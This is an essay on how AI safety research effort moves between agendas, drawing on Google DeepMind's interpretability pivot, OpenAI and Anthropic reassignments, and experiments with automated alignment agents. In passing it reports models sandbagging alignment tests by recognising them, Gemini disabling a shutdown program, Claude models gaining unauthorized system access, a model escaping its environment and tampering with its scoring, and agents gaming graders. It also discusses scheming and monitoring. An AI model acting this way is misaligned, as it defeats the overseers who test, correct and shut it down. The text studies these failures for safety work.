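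Other studies found autoencoders disappointing for making a model forget dangerous knowledge and for steering its behaviour. Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse related to biology, but the Google DeepMind team thought that if the technique were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it clearly did better. The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the whole field had put too much effort into them. It kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

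### Why the team thinks it could have known sooner

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its new approach and admitted to "significant tactical errors" in 2024. For most of that year, the team had judged its autoencoders by how closely their reconstructions matched the model's original activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how close a match had to be before an autoencoder was useful. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), said in a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

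Later work suggests that the score was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a safety goal. For example, a researcher might want developers to be able to tell whether future models are aligned. One obstacle is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so she aims to stop models from acting differently when tested. She can't study future models, so her proxy task is to find a current model that behaves this way and try to stop it. Google DeepMind advises asking whether success on the task would really make you believe you were closer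 to the goal. Better reconstruction by an autoencoder did not give researchers enough reason to believe that.

The team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, for projects that start from curiosity. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a proxy task that can confirm what she has found. If she can't find one, she moves on or extends the limit once. The confirmation can be as simple as correctly predicting how the model will respond to some change.

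It is unclear how much time this would have saved. Linear probes and collections of harmful prompts were available in early 2024, so the team could probably have run a version of its experiment then. But it could easily have blamed a failure on immature autoencoders, and Smith and colleagues write that it is still extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Still, if early tests had shown each new design improving the reconstruction score without closing the gap to ordinary probes, the team might have stopped some months sooner. Even without such tests, it changed its mind after a little over a year, much sooner than MIRI did.

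Proxy tasks can be misleading. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could score perfectly and still miss real deception. The team also discusses an exercise in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Some of the model's training documents were obviously suspicious, so a clever search of them could solve part of the problem. The team considers the exercise great work but doubts that such a search would work on a real hidden goal.

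### The skills that carried over

The team argues that its members' skills "transfer well" to problems outside classic interpretability. It names five strengths:

- working with a model's internals, including changing them to control the model
- investigating one question about a model's behaviour in depth
- forming and testing hypotheses about complicated behaviour when nobody knows the right answer
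- picking out the main causes of a particular response
- finding things in a model that nobody was looking for

Its main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misbehaviour on alignment tests had fallen to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. The team then subtracted the difference from the activations while the model ran, a technique called steering, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

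The result is easy to misread, because the subtraction might itself have pushed the model towards bad behaviour. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely. If the team is right, people used to working with activations had repaired an evaluation of a leading model using only one pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not do better, despite the effort the field had put into them.

The example is better evidence for the skills than for proxy tasks. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it made the model think real people were using it. Lindsey finds objective tests helpful at the end of a project but not particularly helpful before then. One of his projects ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it turned up something interesting. The Google DeepMind team attributes this success partly to unusually good research taste and early access to new models, and doubts that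 many of its readers have these advantages.

The team's own study of shutdown relied on more general skills. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even after they asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a line saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They did not need to look at activations, so in Becker's terms they used their general training rather than their specific knowledge of autoencoders.

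This evidence comes from people who made the move themselves and believe it was a good one. They chose problems that suited their strengths, which should make moving look easier than it would be for researchers assigned to problems by someone else. Nobody has compared the team's output before and after the change, but the team had finished work of the new kind by December 2025, so retraining probably took well under a year.

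### The case for full understanding

Many researchers still want to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days after the Google DeepMind statement. He compares pragmatic work to finding a bug by making the program print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's models, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when it is about to fail.

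Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can measure how much worse a model performs when they replace its activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or when they disable everything outside the part they believe is responsible for a behaviour. Existing methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this by training new models that are easier to understand, and Gao only guesses that the approach will extend to existing ones.

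One critic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a partial answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts also take over, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Another reader defended the ambitious work, arguing that if developers train a model against the signals that simple tools detect, it may learn to hide them, and that a deeper understanding might hold up better. That reader would call an approach promising if it could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with a great deal of work by AI systems.

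The Google DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Barez and colleagues rate ambitious interpretability as long-term, hard to apply to large models, and highly robust to deception. They rate pragmatic interpretability as short-term, easy to apply at scale, and only moderately robust to deception. Two researchers who accept these ratings could still choose different agendas if one expects AGI in three years and the other in twenty.

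Anthropic's work combines both approaches. Lindsey's repair of the Sonnet 4.5 tests is a clear example of the pragmatic approach, but Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious work. Circuit tracing follows the steps of a model's computation, and gives up some rigour so that researchers can use it on the largest models.

The Google DeepMind team argues that one more researcher would do more good on pragmatic problems, because many people already choose basic science for its appeal, but it does not want ambitious work to stop. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field should do, and they admit that they can't easily tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

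### What happened to the old and new work

Research on sparse autoencoders continued after spring 2025. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026, and its title reflects a change in the questions researchers were asking. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on sparse autoencoders, so it is unclear whether the number fell. A count would lag behind any change in interest, because researchers who had already trained autoencoders would still have had results to finish and publish.

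The Google DeepMind team kept its old tools. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the team explained its new approach, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, which combines sparse autoencoders with transcoders, a related tool, for a newer family of Gemma models. The company already had most of the necessary expertise, and outside researchers could use the results even if the team had turned to other work.

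In 2026 the team moved further from classic interpretability. In one project, described in an informal Google DeepMind update, it studied which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had learned only to predict text and gave them supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. They left out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The resulting models behaved very much like the public versions in comparisons covering refusals of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas, and cheating on programming problems.

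This result surprised the team, which now plans to try to improve Gemini's behaviour at the fine-tuning stage. The team warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. The study measured only behaviour and did not examine activations. The team has also built simple AI agents that look for differences in behaviour between two models.

At least one member has moved closer to the main work of building Gemini. Conmy, who coauthored the spring 2025 results, says on his website that he works on post-training, the later stages of a model's training, to make Gemini better aligned. He describes mechanistic interpretability as past work, though his recent papers still include work on steering.

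This direction also suits Google, which has an obvious use for people who can explain and correct Gemini's behaviour. The team denies that it changed course to prove its worth to the company, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. Outside researchers such as Jacob Steinhardt had already made similar arguments, so commercial pressure isn't needed to explain the change, though it may have made the change easier.

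### A new goal for the same people

The Google DeepMind team changed its goal, some of its methods, and the range of problems it would consider. This counts as a change of agenda if an agenda is defined as a shared goal and shared methods. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) lists the new approach separately, as *Pragmatic interpretability*, and estimates that it has 30 to 60 full-time workers. But most of the switching costs were low, because the researchers kept their colleagues, salaries, computers and models, and did not have to learn a new branch of mathematics.

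The team also had another method available as soon as it lost confidence in its old one, as the vision researchers did in 2012 and MIRI did not. The experiment that discredited autoencoders also showed that ordinary probes worked surprisingly well. The team already knew how to use probes and thought developers could monitor models with them using little compute.

The researchers who lost most were probably those whose knowledge was most specific to autoencoders, such as how to design the penalty on active features. The team's experience suggests how much researchers lose when they move between similar kinds of experimental work. They would probably lose at least as much by moving further, for example to agent foundations.

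## Staff reassigned by OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers chose their new aim themselves, but a company can also reassign its staff. OpenAI created a prominent alignment team in 2023 and closed it ten months later. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, and by the end of the year it was moving researchers too.

### The Superalignment team and its compute

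OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the three Toronto researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet entry, and Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research at OpenAI. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over those four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Compute is the processor capacity used to train and run models.

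Few of the new team's first members had to switch subjects, and OpenAI's decision changed the group's size and standing more than their daily work. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said most of the existing alignment team had joined the new one. The existing team had been training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. The new plan kept the work on evaluation and alignment research, and added a test in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their techniques caught the worst problems.

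OpenAI's compute pledge covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, excluding later purchases, so it was smaller than it sounds. If, for illustration, OpenAI's capacity doubled every year and the team kept a fifth of the original chips, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, and would come to about 5% of all the compute used over the four years. OpenAI did not specify how it would count the compute.

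The team apparently never received even the compute OpenAI had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2024). OpenAI has published no figures that would settle the matter, but Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

Compute should be the easiest resource for a company to move, since chips, unlike staff, do not need retraining. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic treats all its processors as interchangeable and divides them between serving customers, its staff's own use, research and building new models. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Because nearly every project can use the same chips, projects compete for them, and a company can easily take them back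 from a project.

### Where the team's leaders went

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. The company dissolved the Superalignment team the same week and spread its remaining members among other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to lead work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, nearly the same agenda he had at OpenAI. The Superalignment team had published the first work on weak-to-strong generalization five months earlier.

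The other cases are less clear. In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says a safe superintelligent system will be its only product. He kept the aim, but the company has published too little for outsiders to tell whether he kept the methods. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over some of Leike's responsibilities, moved to Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He left about six months later for a new company with a broader purpose. Leo Gao, the defender of ambitious interpretability, had been on the Superalignment team and went on studying the insides of models at OpenAI after the team closed.

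Leike's move makes sense in Becker's terms, because a research leader's specialized skill is tied more to an agenda than to a firm, and several firms may pursue the same agenda. If her employer drops the agenda, she can change subjects or change employers. For someone with five years of work left, a year of retraining to change subjects would take up 20% of that time, while losing two months to change employers would take up about 3%. A rival already working on her agenda will probably also pay her well.

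The Superalignment case cannot show what leaders do when an agenda fails, though, because nobody had demonstrated that scalable oversight did not work. Leike had lost confidence in OpenAI, so he had no reason to give up the research. The Google DeepMind team, by contrast, lost confidence in its research aim, changed it, and stayed with the company. Reporters are also more likely to cover the departures of famous people, while an ordinary member who took up another subject would leave little public trace.

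### Anthropic's security drive

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, gives the fullest account of the company's reassignment of staff that year. In early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had become an attractive target for thieves. Anthropic's staff were also using so many autonomous AI agents that the old access controls were no longer enough.

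The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) or reinforcement learning to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

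The drive therefore took most teams two or three months. Anthropic does not say when each engineer started, but the drive was so short that they must have become useful within weeks. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) counts roughly 2,300 people at the company at the end of 2025. The 150 engineers were about 6.5% of that number, and a somewhat smaller share of the staff by April, because the company was growing fast. Its staff had more than doubled within months, so many of the engineers had probably not been on their old projects for long.

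An engineer on a temporary loan loses time learning the new work and, after she returns, picking up her old work again. If she needs two weeks to learn the work and stays for twelve, she spends a sixth of the loan learning. A researcher who needs six months to retrain would return from a loan of that length before she became fully productive. Short loans therefore suit people whose general skills cover most of the new task.

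It was also clear when the tasks were finished. Anthropic's engineers reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and retired old infrastructure. A manager can check whether a cluster blocks outbound traffic, but it would be much harder to write exit criteria for a team asked to find out whether a model is hiding its aims.

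### The incidents that the drive missed

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The drive that moved the 150 engineers had begun almost four months earlier, so the disclosure did not prompt it, although the August post covers both. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

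The first incident therefore happened around the time the security drive began, and the drive did not catch it. The models had internet access because of a mistake in an outside organization's test environment. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company could assign people to the weaknesses it had listed, but extra engineers did not help with this one because nobody had listed it.

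After the disclosure, Anthropic mostly stopped activities rather than moving people. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks, it also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks and the programs that score a model's attempts). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

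The alignment side of the problem took longer. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but calls the subject "unsettled science".

### Moving researchers into alignment

Some alignment problems are close to the work that capability researchers already do. In April, separately from the security drive, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been making environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly. While specialists rebuilt the system, the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them, which required them to learn almost nothing new. Anthropic flagged more than 10%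 of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

Anthropic then tested how much such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved nearly as badly. Anthropic ran this experiment itself and deliberately used a high concentration of bad environments. But if the result holds more widely, anyone who can build a sound training environment already has a skill that alignment needs.

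The repairs still depended on judgement. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Reassigning more people might not fix this, because newcomers may be worse than experienced reviewers at telling real warnings from false alarms.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a larger move of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including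 some senior technical team leaders. Even if only half of these went to alignment itself, that half would roughly equal the estimated 30 to 60 full-time workers in all of pragmatic interpretability.

Anthropic reassigned some of its research leaders, and no reports suggest that they resigned over it. This complicates the idea that companies can reassign engineers but not research leaders. Unlike Leike, who would have had to give up work he thought essential to safety, the Anthropic leaders were joining such work at a company that advertises its concern for safety. They may also have expected to return to their earlier work. Companies can probably move leaders who accept the reason for the move, as long as the new problem uses most of what they know.

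Anthropic had also made the move easier by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so some of the people who would have worked on it had less to do. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway, in which case the company gave up less by delaying than it seemed to.

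It is too early to say how well the researchers will do in their new jobs. Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but Amodei links discoveries on this scale to AI systems that search for vulnerabilities, so the total is weak evidence of what the reassigned staff contributed.

### OpenAI's reorganization in 2026

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in July 2026, putting research and safety under a single executive, Mia Glaese, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes the change as part of "a long line of safety exits and team disbandments".

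A company can change who its researchers report to in a day, because they don't need new skills to work under a different manager. The research may change later if the new manager approves different projects. Heidecke's exit fits the pattern of leaders leaving when a company reorganizes its safety work, but it is not evidence that he took a research agenda elsewhere.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A team can keep its name while losing most of its people or its authority, so both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could clear up much of the dispute by publishing the team's headcount before and after July.

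### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's account has the same weakness, since the company reports its own moves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had already disclosed the delay in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the blogger accepts that something was moved. The numbers of reassigned staff are harder to check because neither company has published who moved, how long they took to become productive, how many went back, or what they produced.

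An outside organization could collect this information if a company gave it access. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes how researchers from the non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could ask a sample of the reassigned researchers how long they took to start doing useful work, which would give a first direct measurement of s for moves into alignment.

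## Whether AI systems can move research effort between agendas faster

Anthropic's engineers could change jobs quickly in 2026 because the new work used skills they already had. AI systems might make almost any move between agendas that quick, since a company could in principle start copies of one model on any agenda the same day. The retraining time s in the formula k = s/T would then be close to zero, and research effort would move as fast as the company could reassign its processors.

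Companies can already reassign processors quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on Astra, one of its latest models, to more secure systems because the model might have had dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59.2% less of the computing power that OpenAI tracked for reinforcement learning, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But the researchers were still doing reinforcement learning, so this is evidence only of how fast companies can reassign chips. It is harder to tell whether a model's research skill can move between agendas as fast.

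### Agents with a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer the most encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and test ways of training a misbehaving model to behave better. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

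For each failure, the team chose a small, freely available model to repair and three to five benchmarks to measure the repair. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results, so they could build on each other's code. On each benchmark, the program calculated

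closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the score before training. If training raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, it closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which punishes uneven results. Two benchmarks at 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.5, but one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have a geometric mean of only 0.3. The team also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

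For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid the researchers $150 an hour.

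The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The $4 figure also excludes the cost of the GPUs and of the people who built the tests.

The speed is still impressive as evidence about switching costs. The same kind of agent moved from sycophancy to privacy violations with only a new briefing, a new literature survey and new benchmarks. But a person who specializes in this sort of training could also switch between these problems fairly easily, because they all belong to one line of work. The best evidence that agents can move further is an earlier experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In that experiment, parallel agents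 improved weak-to-strong training, a topic that OpenAI's Superalignment team started, and did better than a limited human comparison group. These agents also had an automatic score to improve.

Somebody has to build such scores first. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only after extensive checks. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A team therefore needs several good benchmarks to point agents at a new failure. If nobody has made them, the team spends time building benchmarks instead of retraining.

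### Agents with a question to answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do without a score to optimize. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An agent had six days to answer each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, GPUs for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference.

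The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well for Chen's team, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task than with the model.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

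The agents then rejected their hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded to its reviews mostly by adding caveats. Neither started over with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

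The agents gave up individual hypotheses too quickly but never gave up on the project as a whole. When the agent working on tables could not build a detector, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. This weakness matters for moving between agendas because a move usually begins when somebody notices that the current approach is failing. MIRI, by contrast, did abandon its 2017 programme, though it took 44 months to do so.

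Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not just report finding no answer. But when the team repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited, and newer models may already do better.

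*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had agents choose their own research questions. The agents produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated these acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody has checked these ratings against human decisions. During development, rewriting the one or two sentences that set the research area was enough to change the kind of work the agents did. Redirecting an agent to a new area therefore takes almost no effort, but the questions it finds there may not be worth much.

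### What the companies report about their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much research their AI systems do. Anthropic used a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas was at level 5.

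OpenAI announced it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

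Anthropic and OpenAI are measuring their own work, and both gain from seeming ahead. Their figures also cover AI research in general, most of which is not alignment research. Still, the figures fit the two experiments fairly well, since the agents do more and more of the work while people choose the problems and judge the results.

### Who can judge the results

If agents do the research, the people who judge it may become the slowest part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the constraint at Anthropic. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

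overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/a),

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and a is how many times faster it gets. Suppose that agents do 80% of a project 20 times as fast, and people do the remaining 20%, mostly judging results, at their old speed. The project then goes about 4.2 times as fast. If the judges are new to the field and need twice as long, the speed-up falls to about 2.3, and even infinitely fast agents could raise it only to 2.5.

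The switching cost has therefore partly moved from the people who do the research to the people who check it. If a company assigned its agents to the learning-theoretic agenda tomorrow, hardly anyone on its staff could tell a deep theorem from a useless one. If the checkers needed two years of study, the company could store the early results and judge them later, but the agents would work without correction until then.

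In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they rely almost entirely on careful thought, and Carlsmith thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement this way is much weaker.

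Chen's experiment is number-go-up research, and much of interpretability is probably normal science. Agent foundations seems to combine normal science with conceptual research. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, but only people who have thought hard about agency can judge whether its definitions capture what matters.

Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He would automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating everything else. For example, AI systems could help people find flaws in work that they could not judge alone. He admits that nobody knows how much such help can achieve, and doubts that it would let untrained online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

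In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could fail even if the AI systems were not trying to deceive anybody. Many alignment tasks have no clear test of success, so the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe. This danger seems greater when the supervisors are new to an agenda. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, so agreement among a thousand agents could be much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand researchers.

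### Compute and trust

Agents also compete with other work for chips. Raj reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute used by AI-driven research. A company could raise these shares in a day, but it might not want to, as the dispute over OpenAI's compute pledge showed.

More compute also may not produce proportionally more research. In Gan's model of a leading AI company, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. If alignment research behaved the same way, an agenda would need four times the compute to go twice as fast. Chen's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one GPU. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each test long and expensive. They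 say alignment research might then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

The supervisors must also trust the agents. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen's agents proposed, the team's monitors caught cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight involved attempts to mislead the program that approved each method. None of the methods that the team reported as its best came from cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents readily dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

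Carlsmith is more worried about scheming, in which an AI system seeks power and hides that it is doing so. A scheming system could sabotage alignment research or deliberately do it badly. It might also behave differently in different fields, so good work on one agenda would not guarantee honest work on another. For example, a scheming model that had reliably improved benchmark scores might still do deliberately poor research on how to detect scheming.

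Human reviewers cannot read everything AI agents produce. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. Each week, automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. These monitors check for dangerous actions, but judging the quality of the research would take far more human time.

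### Writing up unfinished agendas

Some alignment researchers think people should develop neglected agendas now so that AI systems can take them up later. They expect future systems to do in a short time what would take people decades. Someone will have to tell those systems what to work on, and even a very incomplete agenda would let people make specific requests and rely less on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. On this view, an agenda may be worth advancing even if human work alone could never produce useful results in time.

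This reverses Soares's argument that researchers should drop work that is too slow to finish before AGI. The reversed argument assumes that people will still control AI systems when those systems become capable enough, and will have time to use them.

Chen's experiment offers some evidence against the idea. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human researchers' ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, but both had benchmarks to guide them and read the same survey of earlier work. An idea developed in a day is also a poor substitute for an agenda that a group has developed over years.

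Other results from the same experiment support the argument. When the team removed the literature survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only single runs. The agents also tended to follow the most prominent literature, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy used the same basic approach, so agents left to themselves will probably neglect a small agenda with few papers. Chen's team made the agents more original by accepting only ideas that an AI judge rated as novel, but later behavioural audits gave mixed results.

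Kirgis's agents needed help mainly after their first ideas had failed. The original authors had deliberately given them no hints about promising paths, so a researcher writing up an agenda for AI systems could do better by recording which approaches had failed and why, and what would count as success. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of 15 open research problems, uses a similar format. It gives an agent a published paper, a follow-up direction that the paper's author proposed, the knowledge needed to pursue it, and conditions for success that the author must specify in advance. An AI judge then grades the agent's paper against those conditions.

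A write-up would still leave out its author's tacit knowledge, and she may have moved on to other work before AI systems take up her agenda.

Writing up an agenda might take a researcher only a couple of months. This seems most worthwhile when few people know the agenda and others can check results without their help. Parts of the learning-theoretic agenda meet both conditions, since few people know them and their proofs can be checked formally. The case is weaker for interpretability, which already has a large published literature and many people who could explain it.

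### Which work has become easier to move

Research effort has become much easier to move to problems where progress can be scored reliably. If a company wants to reduce a known failure that already has several good benchmarks, it can have agents working on it within days, and the people supervising the agents need to understand the benchmarks better than the training methods.

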